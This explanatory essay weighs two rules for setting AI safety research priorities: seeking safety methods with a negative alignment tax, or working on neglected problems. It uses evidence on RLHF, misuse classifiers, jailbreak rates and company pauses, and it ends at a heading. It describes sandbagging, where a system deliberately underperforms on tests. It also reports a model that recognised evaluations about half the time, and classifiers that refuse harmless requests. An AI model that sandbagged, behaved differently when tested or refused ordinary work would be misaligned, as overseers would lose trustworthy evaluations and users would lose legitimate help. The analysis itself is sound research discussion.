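# Negative alignment tax and neglectedness as rival guides to AI safety research priorities

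## The two rules and what each assumes

AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, has more open problems than people to work on them, so researchers and funders have to choose among them. Two rules of thumb for choosing conflict. The adoption rule is to look for safety methods that are also profitable for AI companies, because companies use such methods and tend not to use others. The neglectedness rule is to leave profitable methods to the companies, which will fund them anyway, and to work on problems that no business has much reason to solve.

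Suppose a researcher has two years and two possible projects. She could improve how developers train chatbots on human ratings, the technique that turns a raw language model into an assistant people will pay for. Or she could study sandbagging, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a system performing below its real abilities on a test, possibly to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions. The first project sells, but the second doesn't, at least directly, because customers have no way of noticing that a system held back in a laboratory test. Under the adoption rule she should choose the first project, and under the neglectedness rule the second.

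### Alignment, capabilities and training on human ratings

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do, such as write working software or pass a medical exam. Its alignment concerns what it tends to do with them. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper for public-interest institutions that support alignment work, defines alignment as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment more broadly, as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of developers, users or society as a whole.

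The difference between the narrow and wide definitions of alignment affects the choice between the rules. A chatbot that flatters its users because its developer wants them to return is aligned on the narrow definition and arguably misaligned on the wide one. A company has an obvious commercial reason to make its product do what the company intends, but a weaker one to correct an intention that harms somebody else. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) goes further, arguing that a realistic intervention can promote alignment under one concept and be counterproductive under another. The claim that alignment pays is therefore of little use until we know which kind of alignment it refers to.

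The researcher in the example could improve reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training on human ratings. A large language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It can then continue a text fluently, but it follows instructions poorly. The developers next show human raters two or more answers to the same request, and the raters mark which they prefer. The developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the usual version, if answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means a chance of about 73%. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training process adjusts the language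 model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model scores these answers instead of the raters because no team of people could read that many.

RLHF is attractive because, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains, people can rate answers for helpfulness even though they cannot specify it formally. All the leading laboratories use the technique. The safety rationale, in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), is that if raters consistently reward harmless behaviour, training shifts the model towards safer answers. The same paper adds that applying RLHF for helpfulness makes a raw model more usable, which is a commercial benefit. The method assumes, among other things, that raters can recognise a good answer. They may not catch sandbagging, where a system hides an ability, because its answers can look just like those of a system that lacks the ability.

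### The two arguments

Written out as premises, the adoption rule runs like this:

1. AI companies compete, and a company that bears the cost of a safety method while its rivals skip it loses customers, money or time.
2. Companies will therefore mostly decline to adopt methods that cost them much.
3. A method that no company adopts protects nobody.
4. So researchers should look for safety methods that pay the companies that adopt them.

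Jan Leike, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, makes the case for the first two premises in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Customers who care about some ability have an incentive to switch to a competitor whose model is less aligned but better at it. Leike thinks the pressure exists even without competitors, because a less capable model is worth less to customers and every day of delay costs revenue. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had already described the general danger that unaligned AIs would outcompete aligned ones. Leike adds that companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford a large extra cost if nobody enforces alignment standards on all of them. Where a government does enforce them, every rival bears the cost, and the first premise is much weaker.

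Premise 3 is close to a truism at any given moment, but it is less secure over ten years. A regulator can learn from an unused method that a requirement is feasible, or companies may adopt the method later, when an accident makes them willing to pay for it. Research can also protect people without producing a method, for instance by showing that a system is dangerous and should stay in the laboratory. The argument also assumes, though its defenders do not always say so, that some profitable methods work against the dangers that matter. If none did, companies would adopt them eagerly without reducing the risk.

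The neglectedness rule starts from the same companies:

1. Companies fund the safety work that pays them.
2. Where companies already fund the work, one more researcher changes little.
3. Some important safety problems bring in no revenue, and companies leave those largely alone.
4. So researchers who want to reduce risk should work on the problems that companies will leave alone.

Neglectedness here means how few resources a problem receives, or will receive, from others compared with its importance. The second premise draws on two separate ideas, diminishing returns and replaceability. Diminishing returns means that the hundredth person on a problem usually adds less than the tenth. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work at about the same time. If our researcher improves the reward model and a company team would have made the same improvement three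 months later, her contribution is to make it available three months sooner, however good her work is.

The argument for the neglectedness rule also has a gap. It shows where extra effort would add the most new knowledge and concludes that this effort would reduce risk, but that follows only if somebody uses the knowledge. Suppose a researcher finds a reliable way to stop a model from sandbagging, but it makes the model slower and no better at anything customers want. By the rule's first premise, companies had no reason to fund this research, so they may have no reason to use the result either.

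### One claim about profit, two scarce things

Both rules assume that companies do what is profitable. Defenders of the adoption rule use this assumption to predict which finished methods companies will use, while defenders of the neglectedness rule use it to predict which problems companies will fund research on. The first group thinks there are plenty of safety ideas but too few that companies will adopt. The second thinks companies need no help to adopt the ideas that suit them, and that too few people work on everything else.

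Research lowers risk only if it would otherwise have been done late or not at all, and only if it then affects what somebody does. Commercial value makes companies more likely to use a method, but it also makes it less likely that the method needed an outside researcher to find it. The two rules therefore draw opposite conclusions from a project's commercial value, and settling how strongly profit steers companies would not by itself settle the dispute.

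The neglectedness rule needs a stronger version of the claim than the adoption rule does, however. The adoption rule assumes only that companies recognise a profitable method once somebody has shown it to them. The neglectedness rule assumes that they see the profit in advance and pay for the search. Businesses often do the first but not the second, for example because a method may take too long to pay back or because the benefit may go mostly to rivals who copy it. In such cases a project can be both neglected and attractive to adopt, and the rules agree. Much of the disagreement depends on how often that happens in AI safety, which is an empirical question.

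### The alignment tax, and whether to pay it or reduce it

The adoption rule's first premise is about what researchers call the alignment tax. This is the extra money, time or development effort needed to build an aligned AI system rather than an equally useful unaligned one, or the performance lost by doing so.

*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea of an alignment tax to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the spread of the term to Paul Christiano, two early alignment researchers. Yudkowsky (2017) described the idea without using the word "tax" in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, published on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. He compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, while the other takes every shortcut and produces an unaligned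 superintelligence. He proposed that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

Yudkowsky supported the figure mostly with analogies to other kinds of engineering. He wrote that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding, and that NASA has produced almost bug-free software for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line. Careful work needs extra components and longer testing, and it rules out some quick solutions. The analogies are reasonable, but nobody had built either of the two projects, and the number is a judgment about superintelligence. Later writers apply the same term to chatbots and measure the tax on standard tests. A low tax on a chatbot doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he was writing about a much more demanding kind of alignment.

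The discussion site LessWrong describes the two ends of the scale in its entry on the alignment tax. With no tax, a developer loses no performance by aligning the system and so has no reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment makes the system useless. According to the entry, the actual tax probably lies in between. A negative alignment tax would be better than the no-tax end of this scale, because the safety method would make the system more useful or cheaper and the company would gain by adopting it.

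Christiano's talk *Current work in AI alignment*, published in April 2020, separates two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get somebody to pay it. According to the summary on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, this includes persuading individual developers and helping groups coordinate so that no one pays alone. The other is to reduce the tax, either by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. The tax needs to fall only to a level developers are willing to bear, which need not be zero.

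The adoption rule is a strict version of the second approach. It assumes developers will accept almost no alignment tax, so it favors methods whose tax is zero or negative. Christiano's distinction doesn't require this, since a developer with some conscience, or some fear of lawsuits, will accept a small tax. The neglectedness rule relies on the first approach more than its defenders tend to mention. If the cure for sandbagging slows the model down, it will take a law, an agreement between companies or a worried board of directors to get developers to adopt it, and the value of the research depends on one of these arriving in time.

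### What alignment researchers told AE Studio

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) gives some evidence of how people in the field see the relation between safety and capabilities. Published in spring 2024, it reports the answers of about 125 alignment researchers. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop work at AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", first for themselves and later as a prediction of what the community as a whole believes.

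In AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers, about 70% disagreed that alignment research should be avoided if it might also advance capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, AE Studio's later argument that some safety methods improve the product, cites both figures. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be considerably more hostile to capabilities work than they were. Yet more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI progress. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reconciles these answers by proposing that researchers think capabilities are advancing so fast that alignment work adds little to the speed. AE Studio presents this as an interpretation and calls for a more precise follow-up.

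The sample deserves some caution because the respondents selected themselves, almost all of them through AE Studio's posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. The company later described them as over one hundred grant-funded researchers, which is roughly right but slightly high. It said about 80% had funding, or some 100 people, but it also gave $40 to charity for each respondent with a current grant, and the donations for the alignment survey total $3,720, or 93 people. One reader, who had abandoned the questionnaire as too long, guessed that those who finished it were mostly junior and less involved. AE Studio replied that about 75% had done alignment work for more than a year, and that the respondents included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. This addresses the concern about inexperience better than the concern about self-selection.

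The survey's wording limits the result more than its sample does. Almost any research has "some probability" of advancing capabilities, so agreeing with the first statement would commit a respondent to banning most of the field. "Mutually exclusive goals" could mean that one person cannot pursue both, or that progress on one sets back the other, and two respondents complained that the questions on this subject were unclear. Neither statement addresses what a researcher should do first. A firm believer in the neglectedness rule could disagree with both, since the rule ranks projects without forbidding any. The survey is decent evidence that few respondents considered work with capability side effects taboo, but almost no evidence of which rule they would follow.

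AE Studio uses both rules. Its survey respondents generally doubted that existing research was on track to solve alignment or that it covered the plausible approaches well. The company had said beforehand that it favoured neglected approaches, and it took these doubts as a reason to pursue more of them. *The case for a negative alignment tax* ends with a call for researchers and start-up founders to explore neglected approaches that have negative taxes. That advice is consistent only if companies with billions of dollars at stake are overlooking safety methods that would make them money.

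## How the cost of a safety method affects its adoption

The adoption rule assumes that AI companies mostly decline safety methods that cost them much. Since 2025, several companies have published what their safety measures cost, or have given up something whose value outsiders can roughly estimate, so we can compare this assumption with what they did. A company may readily accept one kind of cost and refuse another, so it helps to separate the kinds before looking at the cases.

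### Leike's three taxes

Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the alignment tax into a performance tax, a development tax and a time-to-deployment tax. The performance tax is the drop in a model's performance caused by alignment, such as from a score of Z on some ability to a lower score of Z′. The development tax covers researchers' time, computing power and the wages of human raters. The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a raw model into one aligned enough to sell.

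A company pays the development tax once for each model, and Leike thinks the amount hardly depends on the model's size. He roughly guessed that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions through RLHF, cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. Aligning a model ten times larger would have taken a similar effort, so the tax becomes a smaller share of the total cost as models grow more expensive. The time tax fell because the team could reuse data and code. OpenAI needed about nine months to align GPT-3 and later about three to produce a good model. Leike warned against assuming this trend will continue, since more capable models will at some point need techniques that nobody has finished developing.

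The performance tax recurs with every answer the company sells. Researchers had usually measured it as a drop in test scores, which is hard to translate into money, so Leike proposed measuring it in inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model. If the aligned model needs T% more inference compute to raise its performance from Z′ to the unaligned model's level, Z, the tax is T%. One way to use the extra compute is best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers to the same request and keeps the best. If the aligned model needs best-of-2 on every task to match the unaligned model, it writes two answers instead of one, so the tax is 100%.

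Leike miscalculates the tax in his other example, where the aligned model needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks. He multiplies 4 by 10% and gets 40%, but the unaligned model also writes one answer to each of those tasks, so only three of the four are extra. Over 100 tasks, the unaligned model writes 100 answers and the aligned model writes 90 + 40 = 130, so the tax is 30%. In general, the tax for using best-of-n on a share p of tasks is p × (n − 1), which correctly gives 100% for best-of-2 on every task.

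The measure works only for losses that more computing can repair. If a model refuses a harmless request because its safety training was too strict, asking again may well produce another refusal. Refusals therefore need to be counted separately, as the companies that publish figures on these losses already do.

### Whether a 10% tax is too much

Leike argues that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Many businesses use models through an API and can easily switch suppliers, so a company that charges 10% more than its rivals for the same quality could lose many of these customers in the long run. He exempts AI systems that do alignment research, because they do not compete for customers.

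Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E 2. It launched with cautious restrictions that also interfered with some legitimate uses. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions and found more users. Leike calls this only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways. One large difference was that people could download Stable Diffusion and run it on their own computers for free, which would have attracted users whatever the restrictions. The case is a reasonable illustration of how a performance tax could cause a company to lose its market, but weak evidence that it did.

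The 10% figure is Leike's judgment, and he assumes that rivals sell roughly equal models. A company's profit margin is another way to judge what tax it could bear. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose, for a sense of scale, that half of its costs are inference compute. For every $100 of revenue, it would then spend $89, including $44.50 on running models. If it kept its prices fixed, a 10% tax would be painful but bearable, adding $4.45 in costs and cutting its profit from $11 to about $6.50. A 25% tax would wipe out the profit.

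Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic did badly that quarter compared with OpenAI, partly because users disliked several of its models. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in three months. In a market growing this fast, a company can fall behind a rival and still sell more every month, so Leike's penalty takes longer to arrive than it would in a mature industry.

### The falling cost of misuse classifiers

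The best measurements of a performance tax on a commercial product come from misuse classifiers, which are additional models that read a conversation and block it if, for example, the user is getting help with a biological weapon. They guard against harmful users more than against a misaligned AI, so they are an alignment tax only in a loose sense. But they affect the company as other alignment taxes do, because they add computing to every conversation and block some harmless ones.

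Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving answers its developer has tried to prevent. It reported in *Constitutional Classifiers: Defending against universal jailbreaks* (2025) that a prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of compute. Sharma and colleagues, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), then tested a version that used smaller models to do the checking. It added 23.7% to inference compute and, in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. According to Anthropic's later account, these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

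Sharma and colleagues described this defence as practically viable. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the same costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. By then they had developed, in stages, a system that used much less compute. The table gives their results for each stage. The compute column shows compute use relative to the older system, which is set at 100, and the next column counts the attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

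| System | Relative compute cost | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, stronger classifier if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

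Reading the question and answer together made the system harder to fool, because an attacker could no longer hide a dangerous answer behind code words that only the question explains. It also cost 50% more. The researchers offset this increase by having a cheap classifier screen everything and pass about 10% of the traffic to a stronger one. They then replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the protected model already computes while writing. For a mid-sized open model, they calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of one), compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog had already reported promising results from reusing the model's own computation.

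Anthropic reports that the total overhead is now about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The improvement in refusals is less impressive than Anthropic makes it sound. It reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues puts the older system at 0.073%, which would make the drop about a third. The safety figures also rest on few events. Testers found only one serious jailbreak in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, so the gap between 5.1 and 8.8 could be due to chance. The figure for compute savings is much more reliable because it does not depend on rare events.

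Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, co-wrote *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Its remark about deployment viability is therefore not independent support for his earlier view that a tax of this size puts companies off, though it does come from people who had to run the system. Anthropic was also evidently more willing than the remark suggests to bear some tax of this kind while its researchers worked on reducing it. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the protections included measures against jailbreaks and extra systems to detect and refuse certain harmful requests, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic published the lower-tax version about eight months later.

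The overhead fell by a factor of more than 20 in about a year, so the cost of a first version is a poor guide to what a company will eventually pay. A researcher who followed the adoption rule strictly might have dropped the project because the prototype was expensive and improved nothing that customers pay for.

### Moonshot's hacking score

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot accepted another kind of performance tax. When it introduced its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, it announced that it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Few companies publish such a comparison, which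 corresponds exactly to Leike's Z and Z′.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The score rose by 48 points with the filtering and would have risen by 57.5 without it, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the gain.

It is debatable how much of this was a loss to Moonshot, because the filtering was meant to make the model worse at attacking computers and the lower score is largely the intended benefit. The commercial loss comes from customers with legitimate reasons to want the ability, such as security firms that test their clients' systems. Moonshot tried to limit that loss by keeping general coding skills intact. The decision to filter would have been much harder if it had cut the score for everyday programming by a tenth.

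Moonshot was also under some pressure. American and British government evaluators had found that the safeguards of the earlier Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to NIST, the US standards agency. A week before the new model came out, China had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, which would let anyone, including people abroad, download, run and modify it. The company's stated reason was that it did not want to release open weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability. That may well be sincere, but the timing makes it hard to treat this as a case of a company accepting an alignment tax with nothing to gain.

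### Paying in time

The most visible sacrifices companies have made for safety are delays. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then almost ready for release, could help somebody make biological weapons. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, let them take nearly a week for further tests, which showed that the model was less capable than they had feared. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Amodei found the delay painful because of market pressure. At the time, Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion.

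The delays of 2026 were much longer. Anthropic held back Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary on the company. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking.

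On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, by at least six weeks. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half its lead.

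Tech Trenches doubts that the sacrifice was as large as it looks. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, to protect its weights from theft, in its October filing for a stock market listing, and Tech Trenches takes this to be the same delay. The company also released its revenue-earning products on schedule, including two models in November. These objections cast more doubt on the size of the sacrifice than on whether there was one, because a false statement in a filing to investors carries legal risk. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic warned investors in the filing that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

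Investors do not seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the rise is hard to interpret because a major stock index provider added the company that same day, and funds that follow the indexes had to buy.

Amodei argues that a company can afford such choices because responsible conduct benefits it in other ways. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He says that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that candidates may name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in. If Amodei is right, a safety measure can be profitable even when customers are indifferent to it.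 But this makes the premise that safety measures pay harder to refute, because almost any costly measure might please some recruit or journalist. The premise has a definite meaning only if "paying" refers to revenue and costs that somebody could in principle measure.

### Promises to pause

Companies have been much less willing to bind themselves in advance. In 2023 Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to release certain models until it had strong enough safeguards for them. It argued that this gave it an economic reason to build the safeguards in time, because otherwise it would have nothing new to sell. In effect the policy was a regulation for one company, but TIME noted in 2025 that Anthropic itself judged whether it was complying and could change the policy whenever it wished.

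Anthropic's original safety policy promised that before reaching a given safety level, the company would define the next one and the warning signs to test for. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without fully doing this. A spokesperson replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced that version of the policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reported that the organisers of a public statement criticising the company cited this decision.

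OpenAI has a similar escape clause. According to 80,000 Hours, a 2025 update to its safety framework says the company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its handling of Astra fits the same pattern. After the pause of a few weeks, OpenAI released the model even though outside testers told the company that they could not determine whether it was safe, partly because it recognised about half the time that it was being tested.

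In February Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and in November it voluntarily delayed a training run. These decisions are easier to reconcile when their costs are compared. A six-week delay has a known minimum cost, and the company chooses when it starts and ends. A commitment to stop until a model is safe could halt work for years if the research goes badly, while rivals continue. A cautious finance director could approve the delay and refuse the commitment, even if the company cared about safety just as much in both cases.

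A company may also refuse to pause for reasons that have little to do with profit. A classifier protects people from misuse of the company's own model whatever other companies do, but if one laboratory pauses while the others continue, somebody else develops the dangerous system instead, perhaps with less care. A report summarised by Fudan University argues that a lone laboratory would fall behind without achieving its safety aims. Defenders of the adoption rule therefore can't safely cite abandoned pauses as proof that companies reject costly safety methods, because a company that cared only about safety might abandon a solo pause too.

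### How a law changes the calculation

Suppose a safety method adds 10% to the price of using a model. If only one of five similar companies adopts it, that company charges 110 while the others charge 100, and it loses some customers. If a law makes all five adopt it, they all charge 110 and lose only the customers who would rather do without AI than pay more. A law can therefore get a method adopted without making it more profitable, because companies no longer gain an advantage by refusing it.

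In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". In September, Amodei published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that the only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Joint limits on the pace of progress would require an antitrust exemption, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

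Under its November proposals, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. It wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches. Taken at face value, the proposals mean that Anthropic would accept a delay four to six times as long if its competitors had to accept it too. But asking for a law that may never pass is easy, so the ratio only roughly indicates how much competition holds the company back.

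Existing laws require far less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). At its average rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in under ten minutes. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

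These duties apply to every large developer the laws cover, but they mostly require disclosure. None of the provisions described here would oblige a company to run a classifier that uses 24% more compute or to delay a training run. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from the policy it works by, which suggests that a company can satisfy such a law on paper with little effort. The Illinois audits may be harder to satisfy on paper. Anthropic supported the state transparency laws, but it now argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency is no longer enough and that governments need to do more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards group, made a related complaint about Anthropic's temporary slowdown in September, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad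 hoc decisions.

A law also binds only the competitors within its jurisdiction, and covers only the conduct that inspectors can observe. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two developers. In one scenario, both developers would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will take advantage, and an enforceable rule solves the problem. In another, the leader pauses while the follower rushes to catch up, which is what American companies fear from Chinese ones. An American law does nothing to stop that. Even an international treaty would need some way to check how fast a company is improving its own models, which is difficult because a data centre training a successor looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

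### How large a tax companies will pay

If the premise means that developers adopt only safety methods that are free or profitable, it is false. Anthropic runs classifiers that add about 1% in compute and bring it no obvious benefit from ordinary customers, and its earlier classifiers used more. Moonshot gave up a tenth of its score on an ability that most buyers do not need. Anthropic and OpenAI have each lost weeks of training time, and Anthropic lost about four months with one model when it believed its lead allowed for the delay.

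The premise holds up better for large or open-ended costs. Anthropic's researchers regarded an overhead of about 23% as an obstacle to deployment, and no company in these cases has kept a promise whose cost it could not cap. Leike's figure of 10% lies between the taxes that companies accept readily and those they work hard to remove. These cases don't show more precisely where the limit is, and it probably depends on a company's lead and cash reserves.

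The evidence probably makes companies look more willing to pay for safety than they are, because they have good reason to announce sacrifices but no reason to announce that they rejected a safety method as too expensive. Most of the cases also come from Anthropic, whose founders set out to show that a careful company could succeed commercially. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026. A smaller company with thin margins and no reputation for safety might refuse a method that added even a few percent to its costs.

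The adoption rule is therefore less restrictive than it first appeared. The researcher deciding whether to work on sandbagging doesn't need to find a method that customers will pay for. If her method adds 1 or 2% to the cost of running a model, at least one leading company may well use it without a law requiring it. If the first version adds 25%, she or someone else may be able to reduce that. She would need a government's help if the method required companies to stop selling a model until the problem was solved.

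## When a safety method also improves the product

A company has a commercial reason to adopt a safety method that improves its product, even if no law requires the method and the company doesn't care about safety. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, published by AE Studio in September 2024, argues for looking for such methods. Its premise is that companies will keep building more capable AI because trillions of dollars are at stake. In its best case, a safety technique would remove the risk of an existential catastrophe, and no developer could compete without it.

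AE Studio doesn't expect every trade-off to disappear. A developer can usually make a chatbot more cautious by accepting more refusals of legitimate requests. A better technique could reduce mistaken refusals at every level of caution, but the developer would still have to choose a level. AE Studio called the idea speculative and offered three examples as a proof of concept: RLHF, process supervision (rewarding each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer) and systems with a built-in concern for others.

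Rosenblatt (2025), in *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI*, added ten recent papers to these examples. Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, concedes that not every technique will have a negative tax. Judging by his summaries, four of the ten papers mainly report capability gains in mathematics, common-sense reasoning or planning. A fifth describes a way to lose less ability during RLHF, and that loss is a positive tax. The other five better support his argument. One of them presents Aligner, a small add-on that corrects another model's answers and makes them more helpful, harmless and honest.

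### RLHF

RLHF is AE Studio's main example because the leading laboratories all use it and, in AE Studio's view, do so to stay competitive. Whether they would soon have developed it without safety researchers is a separate question. Early evidence that RLHF improves the product comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which raters compared answers to the kinds of request that OpenAI's customers sent. They preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. If the computing needed to run a model is proportional to its size, InstructGPT could produce the preferred answers with under 1% of the computing. By Leike's measure, that is an alignment tax of about −99%.

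The training itself took little computing. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that the largest InstructGPT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work) to train on imitating human-written answers, and 60 for reinforcement learning. GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640, so the two stages added about 1.8%. These figures leave out the human labels, which may be one reason Leike's guess for the total development cost was higher, at 5 to 20%.

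InstructGPT's scores did fall on standard tests of question answering and translation. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* reports that OpenAI mostly, but not entirely, repaired the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining data into the new training. The same model therefore had a negative tax on the requests customers sent and a small positive one on some academic tests. Leike considered the result on customers' requests more important commercially, though he warned that it did not include the tax from content restrictions and refusals.

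Part of the gain came from making GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of the kind of answer OpenAI wanted. These percentages correspond to leads of about 1.7 and 0.9 points on the log-odds scale that reward models use, so the examples closed nearly half the gap without any training.

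Anthropic found that the tax depended on a model's size. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had reported that modest interventions did not make large models perform worse. Anthropic then used RLHF to train assistants of several sizes to be helpful and harmless. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters performed worse after this training, and the smaller ones performed much worse. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before on language tests that gave them no examples to follow, and equally well on tests that did. Here too, the training seems to have had much the same effect as a good prompt. RLHF also made models that Anthropic had first trained on code better at programming, which Anthropic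 presumed was because they followed instructions better.

The results in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) fit this explanation. Across a set of exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it. This training also made the model worse at estimating how likely its answers were to be correct, which is a loss for honesty. AE Studio is right that GPT-4 is far more useful than its raw version to a customer typing a question, but RLHF hardly changed the model's exam performance.

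These models are several generations old, and today's leading models are all well above Anthropic's threshold. The numbers are therefore out of date, but the explanation probably still applies, because raw models still follow instructions poorly.

### Process supervision

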